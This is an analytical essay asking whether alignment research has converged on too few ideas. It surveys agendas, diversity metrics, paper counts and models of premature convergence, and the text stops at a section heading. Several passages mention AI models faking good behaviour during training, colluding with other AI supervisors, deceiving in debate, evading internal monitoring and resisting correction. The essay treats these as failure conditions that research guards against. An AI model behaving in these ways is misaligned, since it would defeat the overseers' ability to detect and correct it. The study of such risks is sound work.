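# Can independent institutes break intellectual monocultures in alignment research?

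## What is an intellectual monoculture, and what makes an institute independent?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on which topics that field includes. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, do much of the work, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have alignment teams. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do the rest, and the sample of papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes work from all of these. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety employed only about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022.

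Some people in alignment research think the field has bet on too few ideas. The essay *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticizes "putting all our eggs in a few approach baskets". One proposed remedy is to found new institutes with their own money, leaders and staff. Whether that could work depends on what has gone wrong and what the new institutes would be independent of.

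### Research agendas

A research agenda is a line of work with its own core assumptions, methods and explanation of how success would help. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety every year, defines the term more loosely. Its *Methodology* groups work into an agenda based on any of these: similar methods, similar aims, or a common set of leaders and collaborators. By that definition, the field had about 70 agendas in the year to November 2025.

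Two of the 70 show how much agendas can differ. One is reverse engineering, the study of what happens inside current models. A model turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. Researchers try to break that process into interacting components, describe formally what each component computes, and test whether the components have the causal effects the description predicts. Success would let them predict how a model will act in situations nobody has tested, and perhaps change its goals safely. The work rests on the assumption that a model's internals can be divided into parts people can understand.

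The other agenda, asymptotic guarantees, is to prove that if a training process has enough good human data, enough time and a large enough network, the resulting system will meet some specification. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a plan of this kind in May 2025. Its main example is debate, a training game in which AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge who may know less than they do. The team hopes that honesty is the winning strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) lays out the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate needs.

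A proof of this type would typically guarantee good behaviour with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. This leaves two gaps. Standard learning theory treats failures as random, but a capable system might choose when to fail. Training also has to get close to its theoretical limit, and it may not if the model avoids trying certain behaviours while it learns.

Having both agendas is useful because they would fail for different reasons. A proof about debate could still hold if the internals of models turn out to be too tangled to understand, and reverse engineering would be unaffected if real training never approaches the limit in the proof. But reverse engineering attracts much more work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the published form of Arb's survey, lists 33 outputs for it and four for asymptotic guarantees. These counts are rough. The compilers spent about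 two hours on each entry, and a reader reported invented titles in the entry for another agenda.

### What counts as a monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single crop is efficient to grow but one pest can destroy all of it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply it to any research domain in which one approach to producing knowledge spreads at the expense of the alternatives. A narrower definition suits alignment better, in which a field is an intellectual monoculture only if most effort rests on the same few assumptions, so that one mistake would defeat most of the work, and not merely because an approach is popular.

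Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the farming analogy proves little by itself. They consider employers who all use the same hiring algorithm, and they reject several common objections to the practice. Two objections hold up better. A single algorithm wastes the information that many differing judgements would supply together, and it tends to favour candidates who are already well understood over those about whom there is more to learn. Both objections apply to research too, but so does the qualification that one algorithm combining all the others can do at least as well as the separate ones, if anyone can build it. By the same logic, diversity of ideas does not strictly require a diversity of institutes, because one large organisation could house many agendas. The essay about eggs and baskets suggests such an arrangement for the Machine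 Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment nonprofit.

Having many institutes also doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation, recounts an argument by Koch and Peterson about machine learning, where many laboratories judged their work by the same standard tests. Researchers earned prestige by beating the best published score, and deep learning could reliably raise its scores by adding scale. Koch and Peterson partly blame the tests for the rapid decline of rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, after about 2014. Deep learning's later success shows that the field backed a strong method, but it cannot show what the rivals would have achieved with comparable effort.

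Justified consensus looks like a monoculture from outside, since nearly everyone agrees in both cases. The difference is how they came to agree. Researchers once hoped that simple forms of debate would reward honesty, but experiments showed that in some debate games, being honest is intractably harder than deceiving. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. UK AISI accepts the result and is working on a new version of the game to get around it. A field whose members all accept this result is not thereby a monoculture, because they agreed after a test that could have gone the other way.

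Concentration of money is also a separate matter. According to Arb Research, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds work on erasing dangerous knowledge from trained models, tools for managing several AI systems that interact, and tests of what models know about weapons. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb's survey. These projects have little in common except their funder, but several could end at once if it changed its mind.

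Conversely, many companies with separate budgets can support the same approach. Most of the industry funds what Arb calls iterative alignment, the practice of adjusting a model's outputs until they look right. According to Arb, this work relies on a long list of assumptions, including that training a model towards what people want will also steer it away from what they do not want. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense". That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 600 for all of technical AI safety, unless the two counts use different definitions of the field. How concentrated the field looks will depend on which definition one accepts.

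**Similar people** are more likely to share assumptions, but similarity doesn't guarantee it. Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowing, in which everyone uses the same methods, from a monoculture of knowers, in which everyone sees the problem from the same standpoint. They also separate demographic diversity from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in training, skills and ways of solving problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". Yet ideas within one circle can diverge and converge while its members stay much the same. Arb's survey quotes a researcher who spent a decade watching partnerships start from a common project and drift apart over matters of taste. Then the same circle of colleagues suddenly found that they had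 "arrived at a shared space".

Outsiders also enter the field. In the discussion *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, one researcher disputes the charge of monoculture, partly from personal experience. This researcher entered the field despite disliking the approach of its best-known institute, and brought intuitions from numerical computing that others mostly lacked.

### Premature convergence

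A field can become a monoculture through premature convergence, which happens when a community abandons an approach before anyone has the evidence to tell whether it is worse than its rivals. A field can also start as a monoculture, if its founders all share an assumption and nobody ever tries anything else.

A simulation shows how sensible people might converge too early. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, represent a team's research strategy as a list *d* of *N* yes-or-no decisions. The value of the whole strategy is the average of what the decisions contribute:

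$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\big(d_i;\,S(d_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of decision $d_i$, and $S(d_i)$ is the set of *K* other decisions that affect it. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour or flip one of its own decisions, and it keeps the change only if the value rises.

When *K* is zero, the value of each decision doesn't depend on the others, so improving them one at a time leads to the best strategy. When *K* is large, a team can get stuck on a strategy that any single change would make worse, even though changing several decisions together would lead to a much better one. If all the teams have copied each other and settled on the same strategy, none of them is left near the better one. In the model, more copying led to faster early gains but less exploration later. Fazelpour and colleagues focus on AI tools that give every scientist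 the same advice. These tools had a similar effect, except when the problem split into nearly separate parts and scientists used the tools in moderation. Because the landscape is artificial, these results establish a mechanism but not how often it affects real fields.

"Premature" describes the timing of the decision. An approach that a field dropped too soon may still turn out to have been worse.

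### Five kinds of independence

An independent institute is a research organisation with its own legal identity, budget, leadership and power to hire, outside universities and AI companies. The word "independent" covers at least five things:

- **Legal:** the institute is its own legal entity, and no parent organisation can close it or redirect it.
- **Financial:** it has money that no outside party can easily withdraw.
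- **Choice of problems:** its own leaders and researchers decide what to study.
- **Hiring:** it appoints people by its own standards.
- **Access to models and data:** it can examine the systems its research needs without asking a competitor or a critic's target for permission.

An institute can have some of these and lack others. In *Our Research Agenda*, UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It is part of a government ministry, so it has no legal independence and falls outside the definition. Even so, its alignment team chose to concentrate on honesty and asymptotic guarantees, a direction it says differs somewhat from others in the field. The team also planned to pay specialists in areas such as complexity theory who were not then working on alignment.

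Companies sometimes allow the same freedom. Bell Laboratories began by developing commercial telecommunications and later helped found radio astronomy. Arb quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." That is an employer's view of its own workplace, and such freedom lasts only while the employer permits it. Arb notes that OpenAI has not named a successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning systems more capable than people.

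Fred Gage and Eric Isaacs, who led the Salk Institute and the Carnegie Institution for Science, argue in *Independent Science for a Daunting Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that financial independence lets scientists at endowed institutes pursue a question for a decade or more and take up politically awkward subjects. Salk, for example, started a project on carbon-capturing plants in 2017, as the United States was announcing its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Praise for institutes is expected from two people who led them. Their admission that institutes must also stay true to the priorities of founders and funders is more telling, especially since some of the fortunes behind these institutes came from fossil fuels.

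An institute that is free to hire anyone may still recruit from a narrow pool. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points newcomers to two mentoring programmes, seven research organisations and four grantmakers. The list is only a starting point, but an institute that recruits mainly from the same few programmes as other institutes will probably end up with similar staff.

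How much access to models matters depends on the research agenda. A mathematician can work on a proof about debate with little more than paper. Reverse engineering a model requires access to its internals, which a frontier lab can refuse to share. Outsiders can study models with downloadable weights (the numbers set during training), but Arb describes the Chinese companies that release many of these models as "mostly open weights and closed data". Without the training data, outsiders may be unable to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from.

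### How a new institute is supposed to help

The case for founding institutes is a chain with four links:

1. A new organisation forms, with new money.
2. It brings in different people or takes up different problems.
3. Those people or problems lead to different results.
4. The results change what the wider field does.

Gage and Isaacs give an example in which all four held. Vera Rubin, an astronomer at Carnegie, ignored conventional wisdom and kept studying the rotation of spiral galaxies, and her observations eventually helped convince astronomers that dark matter exists. This is one success, chosen by people with an interest in the institution, and it doesn't show how many endowed institutes produced nothing similar.

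A new organisation may not be independent, because it may rely on the same grantmaker as everyone else or on a founder with firm views about the answer. Even if it is independent, it may hire from the usual programmes to work on the usual problems. UK AISI plans to seek out new people and problems from within a ministry, which suggests that an organisation does not always need independence to do this.

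Work on different problems may also produce no results, at least for a long time. UK AISI itself says it is far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees. Alternatively, the newcomers may reach the same conclusions as the established groups. Agreement between people with different starting points is stronger evidence than agreement within one group, but it would not widen the range of ideas.

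The last link depends on people outside the institute. Messeri and Crockett report that scholars from minority groups tend to produce more innovative work and that other scientists take it up less. In alignment, the audience that matters most is very small, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Arb's survey includes an agenda to build open tools for explaining AI systems. The final step in the agenda's account of how this work will help is "Get invited to improve lab processes."

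## Is alignment research a monoculture?

Published alignment research concentrates on a few topics but is not uniform. The evidence for a monoculture is stronger for the training methods companies commonly use on their models, because these methods share most of their known weaknesses. A firmer answer depends on how one groups research agendas and how different one considers those groups to be.

### Measuring diversity

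Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, breaks diversity into variety, balance and disparity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* defines variety as the number of types, balance as how evenly things are spread across them, and disparity as how much the types differ. A field with fifty research agendas has high variety, but it has little balance if nearly everyone works on one agenda, and little disparity if all fifty rest on the same assumption.

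The effective number combines variety and balance. If $p_i$ is the share of the work in group *i*, the effective number is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four equal groups give an effective number of 4. If one group accounts for 85% of the work and the other three for 5% each, the number falls to about 1.4, because squaring the shares gives more weight to large ones. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, so that small parties count for less than large ones.

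### One survey, several answers

The online version of Arb Research's survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, sorts agendas into sections and lists papers and posts for each. Leaving out the separate entries for AI companies, the outputs divide as follows:

| Section | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
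| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

Black-box work changes or checks a model's behaviour, mostly without looking inside it, whereas interpretability studies the internals. Safety by construction aims to build systems with assurances about their outputs.

The sections contain 772 outputs in total, 79% of them in the three largest. The squared shares sum to 0.222, so the effective number of sections is 4.5. By this count, the field is about as concentrated as one with four or five equal sections, which is fairly far from a monoculture.

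But the seven sections contain 74 agendas. If each agenda counts as its own group, the effective number of groups rises to 42. The largest agenda, a collection of attacks on current models, has 57 outputs, or 7% of the total.

Someone worried about shared assumptions could group the work more coarsely. Black-box work, interpretability and evaluations mostly study or adjust today's kind of model, and much of this work might not carry over if future systems are very different. Counting these three sections as one lowers the effective number to 1.6.

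There is also a middle course. One can give each pair of groups a similarity $s_{ij}$, from 0 if they would fail for unrelated reasons to 1 if they would always fail together, with each group fully similar to itself. The effective number then becomes

$$N_s = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j}$$

If the three large sections are half similar to each other and the rest have nothing in common, the result is 2.3. The same 772 outputs can therefore give 42, 4.5, 2.3 or 1.6, depending on judgements about grouping and disparity that a list of papers cannot settle.

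The compilers have changed how they group research. According to Arb's *Methodology*, the main division in the previous edition was between controlling models and understanding them. In the 2025 edition, it is between black-box work, which treats a model as a sealed unit, and white-box work, which looks inside. The compilers also tried to group the papers automatically but found the results poor. The survey's page on *Orthodox Problems* (2025) instead sorts agendas by the problem they might help solve. It lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six under the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction.

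### What the survey misses

Outputs are a poor measure of effort. Arb loosely estimates that more than 500 people work on the two agendas for iterative alignment, which have only 18 listed outputs between them. Reverse engineering has nearly twice as many outputs but an estimated 100 to 200 people. The learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them, has six outputs and three people. Counting staff instead of papers would probably make the field look more concentrated.

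Other gaps have the opposite effect and probably hide some of the field's variety. The compilers try to include early, half-formed ideas but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean problems someone can already write a paper on. They also leave out private documents. Unusual agendas are more likely to exist only as early ideas or in private documents. The total of 772 may also count some work more than once, because a single piece can appear under several agendas.

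Some entries also contain errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, reported that a language model had apparently made up all three titles in the company's entry. The links led to real work, so the count of three was still right. The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, with a placeholder for a link. The reader did not know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb's compilers had used language models for narrow tasks and checked the results by hand, but they missed these errors.

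The survey also can't easily show whether the field is becoming more diverse. It grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its compilers estimate that the field grew only about 20% a year. Much of the increase must therefore come from the compilers having "looked harder", as they put it.

Staff estimates have similar problems. The figure of about 600 technical workers covers 67 active organisations, and its compiler estimated that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and staff by 21%. The largest categories were interpretability, language model safety, and a miscellaneous group that combines work as different as the oversight of very capable systems and defences against misuse. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, employed about 500 more people and grew by roughly 30% a year.

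The compiler guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. This overstates staff numbers in the early years and therefore understates growth. It also means that all the estimated growth comes from new organisations, so the figures cannot show whether newcomers founded institutes or joined existing ones.

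### Shared weaknesses

Two agendas with different names can rest on the same assumptions. *Inoculation prompting* (2025), an entry in Arb's survey, describes asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. *Inference-time: Steering* (2025), another entry, describes changing a model's internal representations or word probabilities while it runs, without altering its weights. Both entries list the same assumptions almost word for word, including that today's kind of model might scale up to human-level AI, that progress will be generally smooth, and that models will not easily learn to deceive without practice. The compilers may have copied the list from one entry to the other, so it is better evidence of how they see the two agendas than of what the researchers believe.

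Dung and Mai (2026) look at shared weaknesses more directly in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many developers hope to protect against failure by combining several imperfect techniques. Suppose there are ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

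Dung and Mai judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback** uses an AI system's judgements in place of some or all of the raters' judgements.
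- **Weak-to-strong generalization** trains a capable model with a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

According to Dung and Mai, all three techniques could fail if AI became far more capable or improved in sudden jumps, if models learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. They could also fail if training on a narrow bad task made a model behave badly in general, or if lessons from alignment training carried over to new situations in dangerous ways. The two that use AI supervisors could also fail if the AI systems colluded. The only condition that would not cause any of the three to fail is an unwillingness to pay for safety, because they are cheap.

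Other techniques have different weaknesses. Debate might expose early deception, but it could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and edits concepts inside a model, does not depend on AI supervisors, but a deceptive model might evade it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only definite weakness these two share is dangerous generalization. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals, avoids that weakness. Its main weakness is that it would probably perform worse than ordinary models, which companies might not accept.

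These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They contradict themselves on iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Their table treats it as safe from deception and collusion, but their text suggests that it may be open to both. They also leave out evaluations and monitoring, which might catch some of the failures. Even so, their analysis bears more directly than a count of topics on whether one mistake would defeat most of the work, which may well be true of the cheap methods.

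Arb's survey gives some evidence of disparity elsewhere in the field. For most agendas, the compilers guess how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to handle. By their guesses, 16 of the 25 black-box agendas aim at an average case, while three of the nine theory agendas aim at a pessimistic case and the other six at the worst case. The theorists therefore seem to make different assumptions, but their section has only 8% of the outputs.

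### What conferences and companies publish

Newer counts cover papers at major conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as safety papers. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including three devoted to ethics and society.

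Evidence from the labs is older. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The effective numbers here come from applying the formula to each set of counts.

| Source | Safety papers | Categories | Largest category | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
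| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2,328 | 17 | Interpretability, 28% | 6.1 |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 19 | Interpretability, 35% | 4.9 |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | 11 | Human feedback, 39% | 4.2 |

A handful of topics dominate both conference counts. In the first, interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on models to expose faults) account for 73% of the papers. In the second, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72%. The two counts overlap heavily, and closely related models classified the papers in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

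Conference papers also give a partial view of the field, because alignment researchers often publish in preprints and blog posts. AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its developers, appears to be one of the subjects that conference counts undercount. Arb's survey lists 22 outputs on it, while the first conference count found nine papers and the second found two.

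Silva and Oduro also found that safety papers used a narrow range of evidence. Automated metrics appeared in 94% of safety papers, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics at the same conferences. Only about 1% of safety papers studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. This uniformity spans topics, so if automated tests mislead researchers about how models behave in use, work on interpretability, training and red-teaming could all go wrong for the same reason.

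The paper mainly argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their definitions produce part of this result, since they class most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. But they recorded mentions of race separately from that classification, and the rarity of those mentions suggests that safety researchers agree on whose problems to study as well as how to study them.

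At the labs, improving human feedback and interpreting models' internals together made up 63% of papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs have commercial reasons to work on feedback, since training on it makes a product more useful and less likely to embarrass the company. They found no papers on control and none specifically on making interactions between AI systems safe. By 2025, all three companies were working on control, according to Arb's survey, which shows that the labs can take up a missing agenda within a year or two. Delaney and colleagues could not count unpublished research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong that introduces their work, also notes that counting papers "misses how good the papers are".

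### One community

The argument that alignment research is a monoculture also rests on who the researchers are and how they entered the field. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, it formed from overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions; and the study of risks to humanity's survival.

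The study examines four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a university group, find the forums, choose a career on the community's advice, and then read safety papers posted on the same forums. Members now bring the community's ideas to their work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

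A common culture doesn't guarantee a common research agenda. The study also excludes, by design, neighbouring groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it cannot show the community's share of all safety research.

That share seems to be falling. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026. These figures miss some affiliations, and a researcher with no formal link may still have learned the subject on the community's forums. But most growth at the conferences now comes from outside the organisations the count tracks. The totals for all years show that newcomers have not yet spread the work evenly across topics, although research on deception and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing.

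### Disagreement, evidence and baselines

Many insiders deny that people in the field think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the community should do. Many held what the interviewer calls traditional views, including the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But opposition to those views was stronger than the interviewer expected, and the field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

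Yet a summary of the same interviews, *Big Picture AI Safety*, lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the mistakes the experts thought the community had made. It also notes that the sample may be biased and lacks people from some key organisations. The two findings are compatible, since researchers can disagree about how AI will develop and still work on the same few methods because those have tools, data and jobs available. If so, their differences of opinion do little to protect the field.

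Critics cite a weak argument that they say survived because too few people questioned it. Ben Garfinkel argued that classic warnings about AI conflated a sudden jump to human-level AI with a sudden jump from there to superintelligence, and so overstated the chance of a catastrophic leap. Defenders reply that many leading researchers knew the classic arguments and accepted only parts of them. Both may be right, since it took someone familiar with the arguments to identify this problem.

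It may also be reasonable for many researchers to work on the same methods if those methods keep improving alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But the essay also says that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, and it presents its graphs as intuitions. Good results today also don't rule out the failures that worry Dung and Mai most, since several of these would appear only in more capable systems or in models that hide their behaviour from tests.

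Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even then, most papers would have no documented independent check of their central claim, which weakens the argument that the field has converged because its methods have been shown to work.

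It is also hard to decide how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines this problem in AI models' answers. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Earlier studies used roughly this kind of baseline and found that real models agreed much more often. But models tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared. Similarly, researchers who converge on an approach may be responding separately to the same good evidence.

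AI ethics is a rough baseline for alignment because Silva and Oduro sorted papers from both fields at the same conferences. Applying the formula to their counts gives an effective number of 7.3 out of 20 categories for ethics and 4.9 out of 19 for safety. Safety therefore looks more concentrated than ethics, its closest neighbour. Dividing interpretability more finely could reverse that order, since Silva and Oduro treat it as one category while Arb's survey splits it into fourteen agendas.

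The second experiment by Jo and colleagues gives a reason to distrust findings of diversity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly correlated, because the statistical method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The similarity became visible only when they added other companies' models. A survey of alignment research that draws its categories from people inside the field could similarly miss an assumption that everyone shares, because it would not show up as a difference between agendas.

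## Why do fields converge too early, and when does separation help?

A field can converge too early even if everyone in it is honest and good at weighing evidence. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of how this happens, and in some of them, keeping research groups apart can protect a good approach from an early run of bad luck. But separation also slows learning and protects bad approaches, so its value depends on the kind of problem a field faces.

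### What is best for a researcher and what is best for a field

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. At first the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. Then Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories when they hear the news. At any given time, nobody is working on the less favoured theory, even though it is almost as likely to be true. Each chemist has acted reasonably, but anyone in charge of the whole community would have kept some people on each theory.

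Kitcher makes the point precise with a case in which *N* researchers can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. If *n* of them use the first method and the rest use the second, the chance that someone succeeds is

$$P(n) = p_1\left(1-e^{-kn}\right) + p_2\left(1-e^{-k(N-n)}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each method would work with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of people to put on the first method is then

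$$n^* = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 100 researchers, *k* is 0.05, and the methods have long-run chances of 60% and 30%. The best split puts 57 people on the better method and 43 on the worse one, which gives an 83% chance of success. If everyone used the better method, the chance would be only 60%. The worse method gets so many people because a 58th person on the better one would add very little.

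The result depends on the size of the field. With the same numbers but only ten researchers, all ten should use the better method. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If the entire field could usefully work on one such method, everyone should work on the more promising one. A small field that splits into many institutes could therefore leave each of them too small to make progress.

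Real researchers choose their own problems, so 43 of them would need a reason to use the worse method. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, suggests in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that competition for credit provides one. Science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, at the expense of others who were close. When many people use the same method, each has only a small chance of being first, so some will do better by trying a less popular one. If everyone using the winning method in the example above has the same chance of getting the credit, selfish researchers would settle into a split of 72 to 28. The field's chance of success would then be 81%, nearly as good as the best possible.

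This result is elegant but fragile, because it requires the researchers to know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to work. According to Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two of the main assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the researchers behave. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, also question whether the rule divides labour well or rewards people fairly, given how news of a discovery spreads. Competition for credit also requires a way to tell when someone has succeeded. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize whether an answer is correct, which is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but much less so for a claim to have aligned a system more capable than people.

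### How sharing results can lose a good option

In Kitcher's account, researchers crowd onto the approach that currently looks best. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, showed that they can get stuck on it because they stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each of which had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. When all four researchers hear both results and update by the rules of probability, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They now all prefer the old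 treatment. Using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

This happens 16% of the time when the new treatment is better, even though nobody in the example is lazy, biased or eager to conform. Without hearing the other person's result, the most optimistic researcher would have kept an estimate of about 56%, and the trials would have continued.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in which researchers see only the results of the people they are linked to. In a ring, each researcher is linked to two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone is linked to everyone else. The ring was more likely to find the better option, but the complete network got there faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the network in two. When only one researcher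 was still using the better option, the complete network of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to abandon it in the next round.

These results gave philosophers a surprising argument for keeping scientists apart. But Zollman's simulations used two options that succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a much wider range of values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

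Larger groups also gained little from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option, while the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took almost a hundred times as long to settle, an average of 1,977 rounds compared with 20.

In these models, separation therefore helps only when a community is small, collects little data at a time, and is comparing options of nearly equal quality. Parts of alignment research may fit this description. Some agendas have only a handful of people working on them, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence for them. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody has a good sense of which real communities resemble which models.

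They also find it odd that the remedy has people share less data in exactly the cases where data is scarce. They suggest that researchers could instead keep testing both options, even when one looks worse, or demand more evidence before dropping either. Both measures let everyone use all the data. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do this often enough, better-connected groups outperform sparsely connected ones.

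Experiments provide some support for limiting communication. In the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) cites several experiments in which people in artificial networks searched for good solutions. Limiting what they could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's performance. Rosenstock and colleagues note that in one of these experiments, the less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

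The historical support is weaker. The standard example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes ulcers. According to the usual story, this widely read study persuaded researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that they do. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) still uses the story to illustrate how a field can converge too soon.

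In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but it suggests that researchers had mostly abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

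Radomski and colleagues do not dispute that the field gave up the theory too soon, but they argue that too much communication was not the reason. They also doubt that historians will easily find another case that fits, partly because a misleading result that circulates widely reaches more critics and usually starts a controversy. Their history of ulcer research points to other causes: earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others could not replicate their results, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. A treatment that works reasonably well can draw people away from a better explanation, and keeping research groups apart would do little to prevent that if they all used the same treatment.

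### Four groups and a new method

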